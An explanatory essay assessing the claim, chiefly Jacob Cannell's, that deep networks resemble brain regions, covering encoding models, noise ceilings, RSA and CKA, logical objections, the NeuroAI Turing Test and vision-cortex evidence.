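# Do deep-learning models resemble parts of the brain? The evidence from neuroscience and interpretability

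## What is the claim that deep networks resemble parts of the brain?

A deep network is a computer program made of many layers of simple units. Engineers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are right, rather than writing its rules by hand. The language models behind ChatGPT and the programs that recognise faces and objects in photographs are deep networks. The design goes back to neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either fires or stays silent, and their framework laid the groundwork for today's networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

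Neuroscientists now also use networks as models of the brain. Some AI researchers go further and claim that deep networks already work like individual parts of the brain, that the likeness grows as networks improve, and that it will extend to the circuits people use to understand one another. The clearest statement of this view is Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, which calls the most powerful networks "increasingly accurate functional equivalents to sub modules of the brain". Most of the essay is about a plan for making advanced AI care about people, and the claim about the brain is one step in that plan. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "functional equivalent" and "module" mean.

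### Units, neurons and recordings

A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. A common choice for f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A single unit can do very little, but stacked layers of units can do much more. In an image recogniser, the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into ears or faces.

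Training usually begins with random weights. The network produces an output, and the training program measures how far it is from the right answer. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to compute how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of a real text. Most current language models are transformers, networks whose layers use "attention" to compute which other words matter to each word and mix in information from them.

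The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and a neuron is much more complex than a unit in a deep network. Neurons excite or inhibit one another with a range of chemicals, signal through the rate and timing of their bursts, and change their behaviour when slow-acting neuromodulators spread through a region. Quanta Magazine reports that it takes five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. A sensible version of the claim must therefore compare the pattern of activity across many units with the pattern across a patch of brain, rather than pairing units with neurons one by one.

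Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks how much oxygen the brain is using in each voxel, a small block of tissue. It covers the whole brain, but a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the signal as a very coarse summary of what hundreds of thousands of neurons are doing. Neuropixels are fine probes that record individual neurons but miss nearly everything else. A match with fMRI data can therefore suggest that a brain region and a network carry similar information, but it reveals little about wiring.

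Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025) describes how Martin Schrimpf tests people on language or vision tasks and compares their behaviour or brain activity with models' results on the same tasks. To compare brain activity, researchers usually fit an encoding model, which predicts the recordings from the network's activations, and test it on stimuli they did not use to fit it.

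The brain systems that matter most for the claim are these:

- The ventral visual stream runs from V1, at the back of the head, to inferior temporal cortex, and supports recognising objects.
- The language network consists of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language.
- The theory-of-mind network, which includes the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, responds selectively when people think about what others believe, want or intend.
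- The hippocampus stores experiences and supports their later recall.
- The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select actions, in close contact with the midbrain reward system.
- The cerebellum specialises more in movement, and the thalamus relays signals to and from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.
- The amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem contribute to emotion and to basic drives such as hunger and fear.

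### Cannell's argument

Cannell's reasoning comes down to four premises.

1. Physical limits push evolution and engineering towards the same efficient designs. Cannell thinks that brains are already "pareto-efficient", meaning that no redesign could save on one resource without spending more of another, so better computers and better networks must move towards the brain.
2. Large networks and the cortex learn the same task, which is to predict their input.
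3. A network's activations predict the activity of the matching cortical region, in some cases almost up to the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach on such noisy data. Cannell regarded this as well established for the ventral visual stream, and as under way for the hippocampus and the language areas.
4. The match generally grows with the size and performance of the network.

The first two are meant as the explanation and the last two as the observations. The match might be real even if the explanation is wrong.

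To support the efficiency premise, Cannell points to parts of network engineering that have counterparts in the brain. Units that output zero below a threshold resemble neurons. Normalisation, which keeps activations within a workable range, resembles a common brain circuit. Attention, he says, does the job of synapses that change strength very quickly. But engineers took the thresholded unit from neuroscience, so its resemblance to neurons is poor evidence of convergence. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, raises the same difficulty about adjustable weights. He gives more credit to ideas that AI researchers found independently and only later recognised in the brain. His tentative example is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward.

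Byrnes also doubts the inference from efficiency. Even if the brain is near the physical limits, he thinks a very different algorithm might get just as close. He still agrees with Cannell about the learning algorithm, though less confidently. But he expects the trained models that the algorithm produces to vary enormously, since the same brain-like algorithm with a thousand different reward functions could yield a thousand different sets of goals. So even proof that networks learn the way brains do wouldn't show that they learn the same things.

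The recent history of AI gives the efficiency premise mixed support. Woods (2026), in *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain*, recalls that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, argued in 2017 that understanding the brain could be vital to building intelligent machines. Language models then succeeded without such understanding. If networks match the brain anyway, copying can't be the whole reason, which fits the idea of convergence. But any convergence has not extended to architecture, because transformers, the design that won, are strikingly unlike the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that they lack internal dynamics and have no way to tell time.

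The prediction premise has a plausible mechanism. As another article in The Transmitter explains, a network that predicts the next word well has to learn how sentences work, what words mean and something of the causal structure that a text describes. But Cannell overstates the point when he writes that the match with the cortex is possible *only* because both systems learn to predict their input. The vision result that he treats as best established began with networks trained to recognise images rather than to predict their input, and those networks still matched monkey brains. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist, told The Transmitter of an "astonishing degree of similarity", which nothing in the training had required. A shared task does not guarantee a match either. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete warns, in McGovern Institute's *Smart bots* (2023), against assuming that training a network on a task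 will make it look like the brain.

The four premises draw on an older view of the brain as a general learner. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts this with the "evolved modularity" view, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made influential. In that view, the mind is a collection of innate programs, each shaped by evolution for a job such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell argues that the genome supplies a rough architecture, a reward system, a general learning procedure and a small library of simple circuits, and that nearly everything else comes from experience. If he is right, a region of cortex is what a general learner becomes when trained on certain data, and an artificial learner trained on the same data should become something similar.

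Cannell's best evidence is a ferret experiment from 2000. Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes into the auditory cortex, which then developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and worked as visual cortex, though not quite as well as the normal kind. Cannell adds that some blind people who navigate by echoes process the clicks largely in "visual" areas. A commenter on the essay objected that specialised regions sit in much the same places in everyone, that damage to one can cause a narrow deficit such as face blindness, and that deep networks need far more data than people do. Cannell answered that damage to hardware also damages the software on it, so both views predict narrow deficits. That answer is fair, but the objection about data is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that brains start with stronger built-in assumptions than networks do.

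Byrnes proposes that large-scale learning happens in the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small innate mechanisms. If that is roughly right, the claim that deep networks resemble parts of the brain is most likely to hold for the cortex and least likely for the systems that set basic drives.

### The extension to other minds

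An AI that grows up among other agents has to predict what they will do. Cannell infers that its model of the world will come to contain models of those agents, with their emotions, plans and goals. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, is for him a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In the right social environment a learner gets it "for free". (He would then connect these models of others to the AI's own motives, which is a separate step with its own difficulties.)

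This argument rests on the pressure to predict, not on brain recordings. Cannell had in mind agents in simulated societies, whereas language models learn mainly from text. But text also seems to teach some guessing about other minds, because it teaches pragmatic inference, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), language models have no ability to do this before training and acquire it as they learn to produce language.

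*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* also cites a finding that the human language network does not respond to tasks that probe theory of mind. A language model could therefore closely match the language network without resembling the circuits for understanding others, so extending the claim to those circuits requires separate evidence.

### A more cautious version

The claim has recently reached a wider public in a more cautious form. In January 2026, Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* excerpted an article that the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig wrote for Foom, an AI safety site. Rorvig writes that AI programs can strongly resemble large-scale brain regions, performing similar functions with very similar patterns of signals. He notes that the programs have no direct counterpart of biochemical signalling, and says that if the comparisons are valid,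 people are surrounding themselves with a "synthetic braintech".

Badr AlKhamissi, a doctoral student at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (EPFL) and first author of the paper that prompted the article, told Rorvig that models keep getting better and that their similarity to the brain is improving too, "probably". He added, "We're not 100% sure about it." His doubt is about the premise that models become more similar to the brain as they perform better, which Cannell had stated as a general rule.

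### Three meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its strictest sense in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A Fodorian module is a specialised mental faculty that works quickly and automatically, with little access to the person's other knowledge. In one visual illusion, for example, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal.

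Neuroscientists often mean something weaker: a region or set of regions that responds selectively to one kind of task. The language network is the standard example. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) reports that Ev Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has found a common language network in scans of around 1,400 people. Such a region can be selective without being sealed off, and its borders can be uncertain. Trafton (2026), in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, describes work at MIT in which areas outside the classic language regions, some in the medial cortex, also responded selectively to language.

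Cannell uses "module" in his own sense, to mean a loop that runs through matching compartments of the cortex, cerebellum, basal ganglia and thalamus. He says the brain has thousands of these generic loops and wires them together flexibly as it learns. But the evidence in his passage on "functional equivalents" mostly concerns cortical regions. A language model that predicts activity in the temporal lobe has matched at most one part of such a loop. The claim is easiest to test, and most likely to be true, if "module" means a functionally selective region, so "brain module" is best taken in that sense.

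### Four grades of resemblance

"Functional equivalent" is just as slippery. Take two pocket calculators that both give 391 for 17 × 23.

Two calculators share *behaviour* if they give the same answer to every problem, including the same wrong answers where they fail, for instance on numbers too long for the display. They share *information* if the same quantities are also present inside them. When multiplying 17 by 23, both hold 17, 23 and 391 in memory, so a technician with enough recordings could learn to read one machine's stored numbers from the other's electrical state.

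The *mechanism* may still differ. To multiply 17 by 23, one calculator works in binary, splits 23 into 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, and adds 272, 68, 34 and 17. The other works in decimal and adds 340 and 51. Damage can reveal the difference, because the binary calculator answers 323 if it loses the 68, while the decimal one can only answer 340 or 51 if it loses one partial result.

Two calculators with identical chips can also differ in their *role in the whole system*. One might be part of a shop till, where its total opens the drawer and updates the stock list, while the other sits on a desk and does the same arithmetic for a different purpose.

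These grades overlap with the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), proposed understanding an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers its physical parts. Shared behaviour is evidence of a shared computation. At the algorithmic level, shared information is a match in representations only, while shared mechanism is a match in both representations and steps. Role belongs with Marr's "why", which depends on the larger system that uses the result. Nobody in this debate claims a match in physical parts, and Cannell thinks it makes no difference whether a system computes with synapses or electronic switches.

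| Grade | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Model and people find the same new items hard and make the same mistakes | Equal average scores, but different mistakes |
| Same information | Activations predict brain activity on unseen stimuli, beyond what simple properties of the stimuli explain | The prediction collapses when researchers remove one trivial property |
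| Same mechanism | Disturbing matching parts causes matching changes in network and brain | The intermediate steps differ, or similar damage causes different deficits |
| Same role | The part receives similar inputs and feeds similar memory, action and motivation | The output steers nothing comparable, or the part has no surrounding system |

A model can predict a brain area's responses without processing information the way that area does. Language models that have processed only text can nevertheless predict how the auditory cortex responds to speech. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, published in The Transmitter, reports that locating and disrupting a model's knowledge of word length immediately eliminated this ability. The model and the cortex did share some information, since longer words take longer to say, but nothing suggests that they shared a way of processing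 sound.

Much of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from their meaning different grades of resemblance. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, told the same magazine that today's networks resemble parts of a real brain significantly more than any earlier models did. Both can be right, because Cobb is talking about mechanism and physical parts, while Feather is comparing networks with the alternatives. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) conclude from the success of encoding models that the representations in language models and the language network correspond at least to some extent, but they expressly decline to call the correspondence one-to-one.

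Cannell makes a stronger claim. He writes that any two networks, whether biological or artificial, will develop equivalent features *and circuits* if they have even vaguely similar architecture and both learn to predict real-world pictures or videos. This is a claim about mechanism, which accurate prediction of brain activity cannot establish. He claims much less about the role of a network in a whole mind. In a footnote, he estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience, but he compares it to a small, impaired "linguistic cortex" without a full brain.

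## How is a network compared with a brain region, and what does a good match show?

Most comparisons of networks with brains use one of two methods (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024, *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design*). Researchers either fit an encoding model, usually by linear regression, or use representational similarity analysis to check whether stimuli that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. They often call the score "brain alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

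### Building an encoding model

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, offer a typical case. They took fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second video clips, and ran the same clips through 47 image and video models. For a single voxel, the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect the voxel's response to each clip in a column of numbers, y. Collect the activations of one layer of the network in a table, X, with a row for each clip and a column for each unit.
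2. Set some clips aside. Höfling and colleagues used 1,000 clips for fitting and kept 102 for the test.
3. Find a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of activations comes as close as possible to the voxel's responses. The usual method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖².
4. Use these weights to predict the voxel's responses to the clips set aside.
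5. Correlate the predictions with the real responses, and divide by the noise ceiling.

In the ridge formula, ‖y − Xβ‖² is the total squared error and λ‖β‖² is a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are usually more weights than stimuli. Höfling and colleagues compressed each layer to 5,919 numbers per clip, so without a penalty the regression could fit all 1,000 responses exactly, including their noise, and then predict responses to new clips poorly. They used the fitting data to choose the penalty's strength, λ, from 19 values ranging from a billionth to a billion, and to pick the best layer of each model for each brain region.

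The network stays fixed while the regression is fitted. Its activations come from training on its own task, such as labelling photographs, and the regression only learns to predict brain responses from them. This makes a good prediction interesting, but the regression has thousands of adjustable weights per voxel, so much of the fit could come from the regression rather than the network. The test is also fair only if the stimuli set aside are really new. Some language studies failed to meet this condition because they put neighbouring passages of the same text in both the training and test sets.

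### The noise ceiling

A voxel never responds exactly the same way twice to the same clip. Researchers therefore repeat the stimuli to estimate how much of the variance in the responses comes from the stimulus rather than noise. If the stimulus accounts for a share s of the variance, even a perfect model can reach a correlation of at most √s with the recordings, a limit called the noise ceiling. A noise ceiling of 0.40 means that the stimulus accounts for 0.40², or 16%, of the variance in the recordings.

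Suppose that a network's predictions correlate at 0.30 with the responses of such a voxel. There are several honest ways to report this.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the noise ceiling | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 | 75% |
| Share of the explainable variance | 0.30² ÷ 0.40² | 56% |
| Share of the raw variance | 0.30² | 9% |

The network that scores 75% accounts for only 9% of the recorded variation, so the score doesn't mean that it explains three quarters of what the brain region does. Most of the other 91% can't be predicted from the stimulus alone, so it would be unfair to count all of it against the network. But "noise" here covers anything that differs between repeats, including a person's wandering thoughts as well as scanner faults, and a full account of the region would have to explain the thoughts.

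The ceiling is also an estimate. If the true ceiling in this example were 0.50, the same network's score would drop from 75% to 60%. Researchers also disagree about which ceiling to use. Some measure how well a person's responses predict their own responses on another occasion, while others measure how well one person's responses predict another's. Höfling and colleagues calculated the second kind in two ways, using either the average of nine people to predict the tenth or a single person to predict another. Averaging reduces noise, so the first method usually gives a higher ceiling. A model can fall short of one ceiling and pass the other, so a percentage of the ceiling means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

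### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher calculates how different the network's two patterns of activation are, usually as 1 minus their correlation, and then does the same for the brain region. Here are invented values for photographs of a cat, a dog and a car:

| Pair | Network | Brain region |
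|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.95 here. The method compares only the distances between stimuli, so it works even if the layer has 5,000 units and the region has 300 voxels. Three pairs are far too few to conclude anything, but the 102 test clips of Höfling and colleagues give 5,151 pairs.

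If both animals in the photographs are brown and the car is red, a second network that responds only to colour might produce the distances 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Its score would be 0.98, higher than the first network's, although it cannot distinguish animals from vehicles. An encoding model has the same problem, because colour would also predict the responses of a voxel that is sensitive to animals rather than colour. Adding a photograph of a brown car would reveal the problem in this example, but real photographs and texts contain thousands of such correlations, and no one can remove them all.

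Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA. After subtracting each unit's and each voxel's average, the researcher computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X holds the network's activations, Y holds the brain's responses to the same stimuli, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if one set of responses is just a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other.

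These measures can rank the same models differently because regression can amplify a faint signal. For example, if 99% of the variation in a layer reflects colour and 1% reflects whether the picture shows an animal, regression can still predict an animal-responsive voxel well by putting large weights on that 1%. RSA and CKA compare the activations without reweighting them, so colour dominates the comparison and the layer scores badly. A good regression score therefore shows that the layer contains the information, while a good RSA score requires the information to be about as prominent in the layer as it is in the brain.

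The choice between regression and RSA affects the results. Höfling and colleagues found that, with regression, their best models predicted activity in almost every visual area of a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did. With RSA, they found no similar sign that models had reached this level.

Two models with identical regression scores may hold the information in different forms. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a single unit in one network behaves just like the recorded neuron, while in another network the regression has to combine every unit in the layer to get the same prediction. To tell such cases apart, the study limited how many units the regression could use. Under tight limits, the gap between trained networks and networks with random weights was generally clearer.

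### Does predicting the brain mean working like it?

Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that doing well on all of these measures does not show that a network does what the brain does. Researchers have grounds to believe that a model that does what the brain does will predict the brain, but inferring from a successful prediction that the model does what the brain does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

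They illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Either clock's reading can be predicted perfectly from the other's, but someone who inferred that they share a mechanism would wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases like this, where different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. The two calculators were another example.

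Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of using the faulty premise only when it suits them. If predicting the brain implied doing what the brain does, then a network that does something else could not be predicting the brain. Networks can behave very differently from people, for example by labeling a panda as a gibbon after a change to the photograph that is too small for a person to see. Researchers who come across this usually say that the network needs better training or a better design, rather than conclude that it never matched the brain.

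The obvious reply is that science hardly ever works by deduction. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* makes the point in general terms: affirming the consequent is a mistake in deductive logic, but most real situations call for learning from experience instead. A successful prediction can raise the probability of a hypothesis without proving it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a shared mechanism after a good match are

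prior odds × P(match if the mechanism is shared) ÷ P(match if it is not).

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a network shares a mechanism with a brain region, and that a network with the right mechanism would match the region 90% of the time. A good match would raise the researcher's estimate to only 22% if networks with the wrong mechanism match 80% of the time, but to 69% if they match 10% of the time.

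Guest and Martin anticipate this reply. They accept cautious wording, such as saying that a network "may" be a good analogue of a human system, and they do not deny that networks are useful models. But they think that probabilistic reasoning is subject to the same constraints, and that inferring the best explanation only works when there are good explanations to choose from. This seems too strong as an objection to probabilistic inference, which only needs a match to be more likely if the network has the right mechanism than if it has a wrong one. Still, it is a fair warning against assuming that a wrong mechanism would rarely produce a match, since the more often it would, the weaker the evidence a match provides.

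According to Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the cognitive psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues think there is remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise objects as people do. They want severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail.

Some comparisons clearly favour one kind of model over its rivals. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, the best models reached 90% of the consistency between one mouse and another, while an older, deeper network for recognising objects in sharper images reached only 56%. This is decent evidence that the mouse's visual system is better described as shallow, low-resolution and general-purpose. The results were more mixed in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023), which scored 15 image recognisers against recordings from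 macaques. Networks with built-in properties of the first visual area, V1, were clearly best at predicting V1, but very different designs scored almost the same in the three later areas, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, with standard deviations below 0.03.

### Putting a known network in the brain's place

That near-tie could mean either that the networks are equally good models of the cortex or that the scoring method can't tell them apart. To check, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, and tested whether they could use the usual scores to identify the right design from six candidates.

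The candidates included three convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image), a transformer, and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activity back into earlier processing. In all but one case, the correct candidate had the same design and training data as the target but different random starting weights, much as two members of a species have the same general anatomy but different synapses. The task was easier than any real experiment because the data had no noise and covered 3,000 units per layer, whereas studies of single neurons usually have a few hundred recording sites.

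With regression, the correct design had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers in three of the targets. In one of these errors, the best match for ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, was CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a real brain might have taken it as evidence for feedback in the visual system. CKA identified the correct design for every target, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

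The researchers then removed the exact design from the candidates and tested only whether the scores could identify the broad family, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. This is closer to the real situation, since nobody expects any current network to be an exact copy of the cortex. The scores of the two families overlapped heavily. With CKA, for example, the difference between the families was not statistically significant for seven layers of a convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target. Convolution and attention process images in very different ways, so this overlap suggests that a score is a poor guide to the brain's mechanism.

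AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, predicted the macaque recordings as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. A second AlexNet is obviously more like the first than a macaque's cortex is, so these scores can be a misleading measure of similarity.

Still, the scores often pointed to the right network, more reliably with realistic images than with textures and noise. CKA also separated the designs better when the researchers measured every unit in the target. Han and colleagues recommend using more natural images, recording more neurons and designing stimuli to separate rival mechanisms. For instance, a network that links only neighbouring parts of an image should not show the interactions between distant parts that a densely connected one might.

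### Do richer networks score higher whatever their mechanism?

A network might also score well simply because its activations carry many different kinds of information. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) tested this in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* using effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent ways a layer's activations vary. A common formula is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where each λ is the variance along one independent direction (unrelated to the λ in ridge regression). Three units have an effective dimensionality of 3 if they vary equally and independently, and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the variances along the three directions are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5.

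One study used 10,000 natural images to measure the effective dimensionality of 568 layers from networks with different tasks and training data. The researchers then fitted encoding models from these layers to human fMRI data and to recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, which had seen 3,200 images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict both kinds of data better, even after controlling for layer depth and network size. Overfitting can't explain this result, because the predictions were scored on images not used for fitting.

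This could happen because a layer that encodes a thousand properties of an image is more likely to include the twenty that matter to a patch of cortex than a layer that encodes fifty. The regression then gives weight to the useful properties and little or none to the rest. In simulations, Elmoznino and Bonner found conditions under which the number of dimensions mattered more than how closely the model's main dimensions lined up with the brain's. Most researchers implicitly assume the opposite. Even under those conditions, a model needed at least moderate overlap with the brain.

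Elmoznino and Bonner think a rich representation may be useful for vision in general, because their high-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories of image. Others have taken the link between high dimensionality and better brain-match scores as a reason to distrust the scores.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that brains may also need high dimensionality to support many kinds of behaviour, so it may be part of the resemblance. They also cite a simple recurrent network that predicts neurons well in the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, despite its low dimensionality, and studies of human vision and hearing that have not found that dimensionality alone decides the score. A mathematical analysis also shows that regression scores depend partly on how well the model's main directions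 line up with the neural data, so dimensions that miss the brain's activity entirely would not help.

These replies show that dimensionality does not fully explain how well a network matches the brain. It may still explain much of the difference in scores within one family of networks. Elmoznino and Bonner studied mostly one family because, as they warn, effective dimensionality is hard to compare across different designs. When a network with higher dimensionality outscores another of the same type, it may simply have more features of every kind.

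### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A score of 75% or 90% of a ceiling does not establish how much resemblance is enough. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Feather and colleagues propose a stricter version for brain models, in which a model must match behaviour and its internal activity must resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's activity resembles another's.

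To apply the internal part, a researcher uses a measure such as regression or RSA to compare every pair of individuals, and then to compare the model with each individual. This gives one spread of brain-to-brain distances and another of model-to-brain distances. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two spreads and the model's distances are not systematically larger. To test a model of a single brain region, researchers can use the internal part alone, which Feather and colleagues regard as a step towards models of the whole brain.

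This can substantially change how we interpret a result. For the earlier voxel, the network reached a correlation of 0.30 against a noise ceiling of 0.40. If another person's brain predicts the voxel with a correlation of 0.32, the network has reached 94% of the brain-to-brain level (leaving aside a further correction for noise in the second person's data), and this dataset leaves hardly any room to detect a better model.

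Feather and colleagues find that models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal level in standard recordings from the macaque's inferior temporal cortex and the mouse's visual cortex, and come close to that level in the rodent entorhinal cortex. The models fall far short in the macaque's dorsomedial frontal cortex, where the tasks involved predicting how a scene will unfold, and they had not reached the brain-to-brain level in human hearing or language either. Cannell's premise that networks predict the matching cortical region almost up to the noise ceiling therefore holds much better for some regions than for others.

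Poor data make the test easier to pass. With few stimuli and noisy recordings, even two human brains will not look much alike, so a model needs only a weak match to pass. Failing to find a difference between two sets of numbers also does not show that they are the same, particularly when the study has only a handful of people. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the test too lenient. They advise collecting more data and treating a pass as a sign that the dataset can no longer rule out the best models.

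A network that captures what most brains have in common may predict a given person's brain responses better than another individual's brain does, because that individual's brain has its own quirks. A similar effect may explain why Höfling and colleagues found that several models with different designs, tasks and training data matched or beat the brain-to-brain level in regression. They classed many of these models as effectively equivalent and proposed a stricter standard, alignment pattern analysis, which also checks whether a model relates to all the other brain regions as the real region does. Another stricter test is to reverse the regression and see whether the neurons can predict the network's units.

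### Evidence from changing the brain's activity

For now, good scores are only weak evidence that networks and brains naturally arrive at the same representations. Researchers have not agreed on what a shared representation is or how best to measure it, and a model can look very brain-like on one measure and ordinary on another. Most of the evidence is also correlational, so a network and a brain region can match because they track different features that happen to occur together, and many different mechanisms could produce the same score. The scores are still some evidence, because nothing in the networks' training required a match and it would be strange if so many showed one for no reason.

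Interventions can provide stronger evidence. Feather and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used networks to produce stimuli that drive real neurons as strongly as possible, a much harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. If a network had matched a group of animal-sensitive neurons only because the animals in the photographs were brown, researchers using it would produce a very brown stimulus, and the neurons would barely respond. The test is somewhat weaker when researchers select the new stimuli from the same kind of photographs or sentences as before, because brownness and animals will still tend to appear together.

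## Do vision networks work like the visual cortex?

The claim should be easiest to confirm in vision, because researchers can record directly from neurons in monkeys' visual areas, alter a picture however they like, and watch how the neurons and the network respond. Vision was also Cannell's best-established case when he wrote in 2022 that networks predict the matching cortical region.

### Recognising objects and predicting neurons

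Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end of the ventral visual stream, help monkeys and people recognise an object from different angles, at different sizes and against different backgrounds. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues reasoned that if IT developed for this job, networks that recognise objects better should also better predict how IT neurons respond, even if the networks were not trained on brain recordings.

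They tested thousands of candidate networks, measuring how accurately each one sorted objects into categories and how well a regression from its units predicted the responses of recording sites in macaque IT. Networks that categorized objects more accurately also tended to predict IT responses better. The team then found a network, trained without any neural data, that matched human performance on a range of recognition tasks. Its top layer accounted for about half of the variance in IT responses, and its middle layers were good predictors of responses in V4, an earlier visual area.

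The trend across the candidate networks is stronger evidence than the single good fit, because a flexible regression can make almost any network look brain-like. The regression was just as flexible for the networks that were bad at recognising objects, yet those networks fit the brain data less well.

Later studies found that the order of a network's layers also matches the order of the visual areas. *STSBench* summarises this work as showing that early layers predict V1 and later layers predict V4 and IT. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model of the ventral visual stream* (2023), for example, the layer that best predicted V4 came earlier in the network than the layer that best predicted IT, with noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT.

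This order is only limited evidence that the networks work like the visual cortex. Each layer builds on the one below, so features become more complex with depth in almost any network, as they do along the ventral stream. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used an untrained network with random weights as a control. In most of the trained networks, the best layer for V4 was higher than the best layer for V1. The two areas shared a best layer in the untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. Depth alone therefore does not produce the order, and only some kinds of training do.

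A network can predict activity in all four visual areas from V1 to V4 without learning a hierarchy. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* by training networks directly on human fMRI data, with a separate branch for each area.

The choice of architecture seems to matter even less. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, compared nine designs on human IT responses to 62 pictures of objects. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the responses well, which resembles the near-tie that Han and colleagues found in macaques.

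### Brain-Score

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues launched in 2018, turned this kind of comparison into a public ranking. It began with still images and the ventral stream, and later added language areas. Slides from a 2025 seminar at EPFL describe how such a benchmark works. The software shows a model the same images the animals saw, reads the activations assigned to V1, V2, V4 and IT, and scores how well they predict the recordings. A separate behavioural test checks whether the model and primates find the same individual images hard, which is stricter than comparing average accuracy. A single model has to account for all the data, so a researcher can't use one network for V1 and another for IT.

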